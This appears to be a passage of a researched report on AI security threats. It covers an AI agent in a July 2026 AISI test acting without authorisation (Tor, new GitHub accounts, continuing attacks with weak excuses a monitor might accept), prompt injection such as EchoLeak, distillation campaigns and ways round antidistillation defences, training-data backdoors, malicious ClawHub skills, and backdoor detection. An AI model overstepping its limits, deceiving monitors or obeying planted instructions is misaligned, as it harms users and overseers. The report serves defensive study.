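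The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Security teams have long treated Tor as a warning sign, so conventional monitoring caught an attacker that nobody had planned for. This was partly luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and might not have used Tor without those restrictions.

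AISI's researchers later replayed the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often continued the attack even in versions where, when asked separately, it said that this would harm real people. Most of the other models tested did the same. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's answers to predict what it will do.

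Reading the agent's reasoning may not be enough either. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can make harmful behaviour harder for a monitor to catch. An automated monitor or a tired analyst might accept the excuse and dismiss the alert.

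Meta disclosed an incident similar to AISI's, according to Scientific American. A testing error had given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the incidents had different causes but that monitoring was lacking in all of them.

### Whether agents only inherit existing access problems

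Some security writers think the main problem is access that companies granted long ago. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First* describes how this happens. A team may spend weeks deciding what its new agent should do, but if the agent runs inside an existing application, it can reach everything the application's account can reach. Convective is a consultancy that sells this kind of work, but its description is accurate.

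The survey that Zorz reports provides some evidence for this view. About a quarter of respondents reported each of three problems: an AI system had connected to something without security approval, reached data it shouldn't have seen, or started an action nobody had approved. A company can have all of these problems without an attacker, and ordinary permissions can prevent many of them. Yet only a quarter of respondents listed an explicit definition of what an agent may do among their two main controls for AI.

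But agents do create some new risk. Before a company installs an assistant, a stranger who emails an employee can get at her files only by deceiving her or by getting a malicious program to run. Afterward, the stranger may be able to get at them with text that the employee never reads. Her permissions haven't changed, but more people can influence how her account uses them.

Employees can be confused deputies too, as a defender of the inherited-risk view could point out, since criminals have long emailed staff and asked for files. The difference is therefore one of degree. But an employee has to read the message and believe it, and if she replies with the file, she sends an email that data loss prevention can check. Employees also differ from one another, whereas thousands of companies may use the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios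 and on several families of models, so an attacker may be able to reuse the same wording against many companies.

RK recommends mostly traditional remedies, such as narrow permissions and human approval for important actions, but accepts that agents can be attacked in ways that chatbots couldn't. RK also writes that this kind of risk has almost nothing to do with the model itself. The competition results count against that claim, because each attempted attack was 17 times as likely to succeed on the most vulnerable model as on the least vulnerable.

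The July 2026 test doesn't fit the inherited-risk argument well either, because the agent created new GitHub accounts for itself, which an audit of existing permissions wouldn't have listed. But restricting outgoing connections, a very old kind of control, would have stopped the agent from reaching GitHub.

In EchoLeak, ordinary access control would have done little to stop the email from arriving or Copilot from retrieving it. A company has to accept email from strangers, and an employee is allowed to read her own mailbox, so Copilot was allowed to read it too. Preventing the retrieval would have required a restriction on Copilot that the employee doesn't have, such as a ban on using outside email to answer questions about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would then have failed by design. The ban would also make Copilot less useful. For example, it could no longer answer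 a customer's question about a late delivery by combining the customer's email with the company's delivery schedule.

Narrower permissions would have reduced the amount of data Copilot could take. This would make a big difference at a company where everyone can open the salary files, but it wouldn't protect the documents an employee needs for her job.

Ordinary restrictions should have stopped the data from leaving. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data like this, so removing any one prevents the theft. Microsoft had tried to block the way out with its list of approved addresses, but one approved service would fetch content from anywhere. Without that gap, the automatic request would have failed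 even after the model followed the attacker's instructions, and the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link.

Stopping data from leaving the company doesn't prevent attacks that cause harm inside it. In one of the competition's scenarios, a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. No data leaves the company, and the assistant needs only permission to manage the employee's mailbox, which its job requires.

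## Copying a model through ordinary queries

A company can copy much of what a rival's language model does by opening an account with the rival, asking the model a great many questions, and training its own model on the answers. Tools that guard against theft usually assume that a thief must get in without permission or take a file out of the network. This kind of copying requires neither, because the customer uses a valid account and receives only the answers that the rival sells.

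### Distillation and stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a developer sets through training and that determine the model's output. Anyone who steals the weights file has the model itself and can run it elsewhere. The usual security tools suit this threat fairly well because the thief has to reach a protected server and move a very large file off it.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without needing its weights. To train a new model, called the student, a developer sends prompts, such as several thousand programming problems, to the existing model, called the teacher. The developer then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. The two models can have quite different designs.

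Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that written-out reasoning is especially valuable for copying a model, because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as how to answer it. Many suppliers also used to return the probability of each possible next word, which carries more information than the chosen word alone. They have since restricted this because of the risk of copying, so AI companies had foreseen at least part of the threat.

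A distilled model is usually a worse copy than a stolen one. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes a White House memorandum as saying that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on selected tests. Whoever makes the copy also needs a student model and computers to train it on.

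The supplier can store every prompt and answer, so it has much better records than a victim of EchoLeak would have had. But each prompt looks like ordinary paid work and matches no detection rule. The supplier objects to the answers being used to train another model, and that training happens on the computers of whoever is copying the model, where the supplier records nothing. It has to infer the purpose of the prompts from their content and from who seems to be sending them.

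### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude in this way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they used resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the accounts to the company |
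|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of other software | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

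Metadata here means the details that accompany a request, not its text. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same customers behave the same way. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced the kind of training data that Libon and colleagues describe.

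Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch that quickly, but probably not across thousands of supposedly separate accounts.

Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic published no logs, only an approximate example of a prompt. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, and used its account to argue for export controls on advanced chips. But other companies have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by "new, obfuscated methods". Google described a case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight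 Distillation Attacks*).

The Chinese government rejected similar accusations from the White House in April. Asia Times reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called them groundless, and Uren quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington calling them "pure slander". DeepSeek says it used distillation to train its V4 model on the outputs of ten teacher models. Developers often distil their own models, so DeepSeek isn't admitting that it copied Claude.

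### Why a limit on each account misses the pattern

A supplier's simplest defence is to limit how much each account can use the model. On Anthropic's figures, the average account didn't use it much:

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000 \text{ exchanges}}{24{,}000 \text{ accounts}} \approx 667 \text{ exchanges per account}$$

Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted. If they lasted three months, the average account's 667 exchanges would come to about seven a day, and a programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send more. A limit low enough to stop the average account would therefore have stopped many paying customers too.

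The average also varied widely by company. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which implies an average of 3,400 to 17,000 exchanges per account, compared with roughly 560 for the other two companies. A limit of 3,000 exchanges per account would have cut off Moonshot's average account, but the average account in the other campaigns would have used less than a fifth of that limit.

Stricter limits do force the copier to use more accounts. With a limit of 100 exchanges per account, 16 million exchanges would take 160,000 accounts. But the supplier still wouldn't know which accounts belonged to the campaign, and Anthropic says a new account replaced each one it banned.

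The text of a single request reveals little more. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". Many real analysts write similar prompts. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

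As an invented example of what the comparison adds, suppose that one genuine account in 1,000 uses this kind of prompt in a given week. A supplier with a million customers would find 1,000 such accounts, and investigating them all would waste time. But suppose 300 accounts share a handful of payment cards. If they belonged to unconnected customers, the supplier would expect 0.3 of them to use the prompt, so coincidence would not plausibly explain 200 of them using it.

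The pattern might still be innocent, since a consultancy could have bought 300 accounts for its analysts and given them all the same template. The supplier would need further evidence, such as whether the accounts run day and night. It would also need to keep payment records, network addresses and prompts in a form it can compare, much as a company needs joined records to connect BabyShark's encoding step with its upload.

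### Resellers and genuine customers

Resellers make the comparison harder because their accounts carry other people's requests too. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with unrelated ones from its other customers.

Suppose one request in ten on such a network is for distillation. An account that sends 700 requests would then send 70 for the copier and 630 for other people. A rule that flags accounts used mainly for copying would miss every account with this mix. Flagging the whole network would catch the copier, but it would also label thousands of people as copiers because they bought access from the same reseller. Some of these people may be breaking Anthropic's regional restrictions, but that is a different offence. Anthropic doesn't explain how it kept the other customers' requests out of its total.

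The US government has published a longer list of warning signs. CyberInsider reports that it includes business-scale traffic from consumer subscriptions, new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately, automated activity around the clock, and accounts used from several network addresses. Each could help, but a programmer who leaves an AI agent running overnight would show at least two of them. Copiers are presumably a tiny share of all customers, so these rules are also likely to flag many legitimate customers for each copier they catch.

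Copiers can also spread a campaign so widely that no supplier sees much of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the advisory that contains those warning signs, describes copiers who send requests through suppliers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically when one route closes. The agencies therefore want these businesses to compare their records. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the suppliers are competitors, and that the advisory doesn't say who would organise the record sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

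The agencies could describe most of the campaigns with entries from MITRE's ATLAS. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists matches from preparing resources to extracting data. Four methods had no entry: evading regional and subscription limits with pools of accounts, routing all requests through one central system, automatically removing identifying metadata, and choosing routes by cost. These are mostly ways to buy access cheaply and anonymously, which may be why a catalogue of technical attacks lacked them, but they make the copying hard to detect.

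### Testing defences against stronger copiers

If a supplier can't reliably identify copiers, it can try to make its answers less useful for training. This is difficult to do without also making the answers less useful to everyone else.

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can judge such a defence without saying what the copier can do. They describe a copier by three things. The query budget, Q, is the total number of requests. The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts, which matters separately because good prompts are hard to write but easy to repeat. The interface profile, P, covers what the supplier lets a customer send and see, such as whether it shows the model's reasoning in full or only in summary. They set no limit on what the copier does afterwards on its own computers, since the supplier can't prevent it.

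Earlier tests of these defences mostly assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues tried slightly more capable copiers against antidistillation sampling, a defence that Savani and colleagues published in 2025. As the teacher (the model being copied) writes, the defence steers it towards words that should harm a student (the copy) trained on them. It estimates this harm using a small model in place of the student. In the original evaluation, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%, while the teacher's fell by 20%.

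The new tests used 5,231 school-level maths problems, the same models as the original evaluation, and five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of problems. At the higher strengths, the original copier's student had done worse than it would have without the teacher's answers. But the altered answers often contained repeated passages, and when Libon and colleagues deleted these before training, the student did better than it had untrained at every strength. The copier needed no extra requests and no knowledge of how the defence worked.

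They then let the copier ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many requests as problems (Q = 2D), the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings. The stronger settings weaken the defence in another way, because they give honest customers more wrong answers. Those customers then have to ask again too, and a supplier can hardly forbid copiers from retrying as often as honest customers do.

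If every attempt had a 70% chance of being right, a customer would need an average of about 1.4 attempts (1/0.7) per problem. A copier who retried at the same rate would send about 7,500 requests for the 5,231 problems. Libon and colleagues estimated the number of retries from the teacher's actual answers and found that a budget based on this estimate restored nearly all of the student's accuracy at the stronger settings.

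Finally, they added prefill to the interface. Some suppliers offer this feature, which lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Starting every answer with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about another five percentage points. With enough requests, the student then came close to full recovery at all five strengths.

These tests covered one defence, on small models and easy maths. The copier could also tell which answers were wrong, which is much harder with legal advice or a long piece of software. A defence that spoils answers in ways the copier can't check might last longer. On the other hand, the tests allowed at most about 21,000 requests. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were over 600 times as many, though spread over much broader work. Allouah and colleagues, cited by Libon and colleagues, also found such defences much weaker against a student that gives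 more weight to the most useful answers.

Suppliers have already changed their interfaces. Anthropic removed prefill from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have shown customers summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. Libon and colleagues didn't measure how much these changes help. A summary withholds some training material no matter how many queries the copier sends, but it also gives honest customers less to check the answer against.

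The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering answers only for suspected copiers. A supplier might reduce the depth of reasoning, vary the style, or send the requests to a weaker model. This spares most customers but makes errors in detection more serious. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advise against telling the account holder, because a copier who knew would switch to another route. A business flagged by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing why. Copiers may find out anyway, since the agencies say copiers already check the quality of the answers they receive.

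### The US government's response

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, about distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. The memorandum named no companies. It promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable.

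Uren thinks these measures are reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese companies. He compares them with the US government's failed efforts to stop earlier theft of intellectual property. He would add tighter controls on chip exports, since a company that copies a model still needs chips for training. The think tank IAPS also recommends measures that link distillation to chips in its policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks*. The day before the White House acted, a House committee advanced a bill to create a public list of companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

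In an advisory that followed on 8 September, the three agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the government directed the companies.

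According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have helped to train R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their dates would still be wrong. These inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied which models, though they don't refute the general accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had also made from their own records.

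The advisory also does not establish how much the copying helped. The agencies say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they give no alternative figure. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which supports sanctions, accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

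### An attack, a breach of terms or common practice

People who call this an attack point mainly to how the companies got their answers. The companies used fraudulent accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its supplier's rules, and hid their location. Anthropic adds that a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible, because a student trained on coding answers is unlikely to learn from them what the teacher refuses to do. But Anthropic reports no safety tests of the three companies' models, and a developer can train safeguards into a distilled model afterwards.

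Others would call it a breach of contract, because the customer apparently paid for at least some of the answers and then used them in a way the supplier forbids. American law doesn't clearly treat that as theft. The same Just Security article calls it an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and suggests that a charge of unauthorised access might fit better because the accounts were fraudulent.

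Distillation is common practice. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and MeriTalk reports that the White House memorandum calls it a "vital part" of the AI ecosystem. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot did not need to evade anything to use it.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction online and notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by writers who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral complaint, especially if the Chinese companies paid for their answers, but it doesn't justify using fraudulent accounts or affect whether the campaigns took place.

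A supplier can include distillation in its threat model without deciding what to call it, because its loss is the same either way. The label matters more once the supplier has found a suspect. Closing an account for a breach of terms is a routine decision that the supplier can reverse. Giving a customer's details to competitors and the government, as the agencies propose, requires much stronger evidence, because it could do lasting harm to a business that only used the same reseller as the copier.

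## Tampered training data, models and add-ons

A company that installs an AI model, or an add-on for an AI agent, has to trust whoever made it. Security teams usually scan new software for malicious code and check that it comes from an approved source. A harmful AI component can pass both checks, because the harm may lie in what a model has learned or in plain English instructions to an agent, and an honest publisher may pass it on without knowing. As Techzine points out, poisoned models often work as expected until they encounter a particular trigger.

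### Training data, model files and add-ons

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can post text that teaches a model to misbehave, usually only when a certain phrase or circumstance, called the trigger, appears in its input. Researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor, although it isn't a separate program like the backdoor in the SolarWinds updates.

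Many companies also download finished models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers. A model file can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when a computer loads the model, and malware scanners are the first line of defence against that. The weights themselves can also contain a backdoor, but they are only numbers, so a malware scanner has no code to recognise.

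Add-ons give an agent new instructions or tools. A malicious add-on works much like prompt injection by email, except that the attacker's instructions arrive in something the user chose to install.

| Entry point | What a malware scan can show | What a digital signature can show | What a provenance check can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very little, because poisoned documents can be ordinary prose | Nobody has altered the collection since its owner signed it | Which websites the text came from | Whether someone wrote part of it to mislead a model |
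| Model file | Whether the file contains known malicious code | Who published the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Which earlier model and data the publisher reports using | How the model behaves on a rare trigger |
| Add-on | Whether the package contains known malware | Who signed this version | Who the publisher is and what else they have published | Whether the instructions serve the user, and what the add-on will fetch later |

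These checks are still worth making. A signature check, for example, would reveal that someone had replaced a model file on a download site. But if a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned text and then signed it, the signature would be valid.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

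The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger of these saw far more clean text. The rest, all in the two smaller sizes, trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

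To measure the attack's effect, the researchers gave each model 300 extracts of ordinary text, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the writing had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

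The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, this was a tiny share of the training data:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model, the share was about 22 times as large, at 0.0035%, yet the attack worked on both models. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's data, an attacker would have had to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. The amount of clean text probably matters so little because hardly any of it contains the trigger, so it doesn't correct what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

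The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. This result may matter more to ordinary companies, which are much more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch.

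The result has important limits. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones, and a customer would soon notice the backdoor's gibberish. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

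Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into a developer's training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. The defender also has the advantage of moving second, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the trained model.

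### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous planted behaviour, downloading and running a program from the attacker's website. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text with some poisoned documents mixed in. They also included post-training, using only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

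The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. The most effective trigger was one that could occur naturally in a user's work, a file path containing a certain company's name. With this trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

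But 0.1% of this training data was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried the rare trigger with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the earlier study. In a single training run, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. So it would be wrong to say that 250 documents can make an agent attack its user. The number needed seems to depend heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training.

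The effect of model size is more worrying. All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, but the attack's success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Nobody knows whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, against 58.3% for a clean one. They almost never produced the command without the trigger. Filtering the training data would also have been difficult, because many of the poisoned documents read like routine technical writing. However, the agent still has to run a command on a computer, where endpoint detection can record it. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring and restricting such actions more practical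 than trying to guarantee clean data.

Other work suggests that post-training can remove much of the effect of some poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested text placed in public discussions to make models favour one thing over another, such as one of two products. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The larger models recovered better, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. This difference may be because ordinary examples can correct a general preference but not a response to a trigger that none of them contains.

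Damage to a model's general quality follows a different pattern again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, grew with the poisoned share of the data, ε:

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

C and a are constants fitted to each case, and they change with the model's size and how long it has trained. So a fixed number of bad documents should do less general damage as the clean data grows. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found applies to triggers, so it doesn't mean that any 250 false or badly written web pages will damage a model.

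In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models. The results show that such attacks are possible under certain conditions, but not how often anyone has carried one out against a model in use.

### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

There is evidence about agent add-ons from outside the laboratory. OpenClaw is an AI agent that can work with a user's files, accounts and command line. Its marketplace, ClawHub, offers add-ons called skills, which are mostly written instructions. *ClawdPwned*, a research paper on malicious skills, notes that users connect OpenClaw to workplace chats and financial accounts, so a bad skill can do a lot of damage.

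*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the first large wave of malicious skills came to light in early February 2026, when researchers at the security company Koi analysed the ClawHub marketplace and documented 341 of them. Another company, Bitdefender, found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks.

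Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious package that posed as the official tool for managing AI skills. Snyk found it on 2 February, and it disappeared from the marketplace the next day. By then, Snyk had also found a variant that was still available and had nearly 100 installations.

Many of the early skills told the agent to download conventional malware, which scanners could look for. ClawHub responded by adding the scanners ClawScan and VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products. Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks then reviewed the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills still available.

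Three of the five skills delivered programs that steal data from Macs. One of these included an enormous file, and many scanners skip files above a certain size. VirusTotal passed the skill, which was still available in mid-May although another security company had exposed it in March. A second skill passed ClawHub's checks despite using almost the same instructions as more than 300 skills from the first wave. The attacks were already public and better scanning could have caught them, so these failures don't support the argument that scanners miss only what nobody has foreseen.

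The other two skills needed no malware. One claimed to give advice on financial products. Before answering any question, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. An honest comparison service might also fetch a list and earn commissions, so the code alone doesn't reveal the deception. The publisher could change the list at any time, so even a perfect scan at installation couldn't show what the skill would recommend a month later. Checking the website's reputation might have helped, since the site had appeared in earlier attacks.

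The last skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, so that the publisher could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else. According to Unit 42, outsiders could then mistake the agents' coordinated buying for real demand, and the publisher could sell to them at a profit.

Unit 42 found all five by examining the marketplace, not by investigating a victim's alerts. It reported them to ClawHub, and OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts. The report doesn't say how many skills Unit 42 examined or give any losses, so it can't show how common such skills were or how much harm they did. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such skills. But the deletions and Snyk's installation count are much stronger evidence of a present danger than the experiments on poisoned training data.

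### Searching a model for planted behaviour

A company is unlikely to find a model's trigger by testing, because there are far too many possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a three-token trigger could be any of 125 trillion combinations. Researchers therefore look for traces that the poisoning left behind.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner first gets the suspect model to repeat fragments of its training data, using 510 different settings. It then looks for recurring strings and places each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model's output less varied, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because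 part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) with no false alarms. But a test like this can't rule out a low false alarm rate, and if poisoned models were rare, even a 1% rate would mean that most flagged models were clean. In a collection of 10,000 models with 10 poisoned ones, the scanner would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about 100.

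Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the responses vary, as with insecure code. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model that runs only on a supplier's servers. Some backdoors may leave little for it to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

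Their own method compares the suspect model with a second model that they trust. They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. On eight backdoored models, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger much higher than chance would predict. It also picked up signs of political censorship in Qwen2.5, a publicly released Chinese model, so it can find conditional behaviour that no researcher planted as a test. But a person has to interpret the ranking to decide whether a model is backdoored, and the researchers deliberately included some test prompts that were close to the triggers.

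A customer without the model's files can only study its output. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and gave a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean ones. If rounds were independent, 100 rounds would find a trigger in about 89% of backdoored models but wrongly flag about 16% of clean ones. But the results varied a lot between models, and both false alarms came from the same clean model.

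Another approach is to detect triggers while the model is in use. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) studied backdoors built into the structure of models that handle both images and text. Its detector caught 92.4% of triggered inputs on one task, with a false alarm rate of 9.93%, and all 500 on another, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%. Even the lower rate would mean 26 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless requests.

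Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that to find a backdoor, a defender has to know what the attacker wanted to achieve, because normal models also respond to countless phrases in special ways. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, which is technically much like a backdoor but harmless. A search for any unusual response would therefore produce many false alarms. Even when they gave their methods the planted behaviour, the best one recovered the trigger only 42% of the time, and two others never did. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers from simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

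This may be too pessimistic, since the Microsoft scanner found most of its test backdoors without knowing their purpose. But those backdoors weren't designed to evade it, and Khilar's results show how much that can matter. His method reads a model's weights without running the model and looks for tokens to which the weights have become unusually sensitive. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. An initial version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but a correction reduced that to none. Khilar then tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked. It recovered 0 of 16 triggers against one kind of attacker and 0 of 2 against another, even though most of these backdoors still worked.

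Cryptographers have proved, under standard mathematical assumptions, that an attacker can give some kinds of neural network a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will reveal. Khilar points out that these proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data has much less control, and other theoretical work suggests that backdoors planted this way should be detectable. A scan is therefore more reassuring for a model from an honest developer who may have collected poisoned text than for one from a publisher the company has no reason to trust.

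## Methods for widening a threat model

A company that installs an AI assistant can widen its threat model by looking up attacks on AI in a catalogue and adding those that apply. It can also extend a method it already uses, such as STRIDE, or start from the losses it can't accept and work backwards to the actions that could cause them.

As a test case, suppose the email assistant described earlier, which acts with an employee's permissions, also has a company-installed add-on that looks up parcels on a courier's website. An outsider could hide instructions in an email or tamper with the add-on to make the assistant do harm using valid permissions. The assistant could also do such harm by mistake, without an attacker.

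### Looking up known attacks

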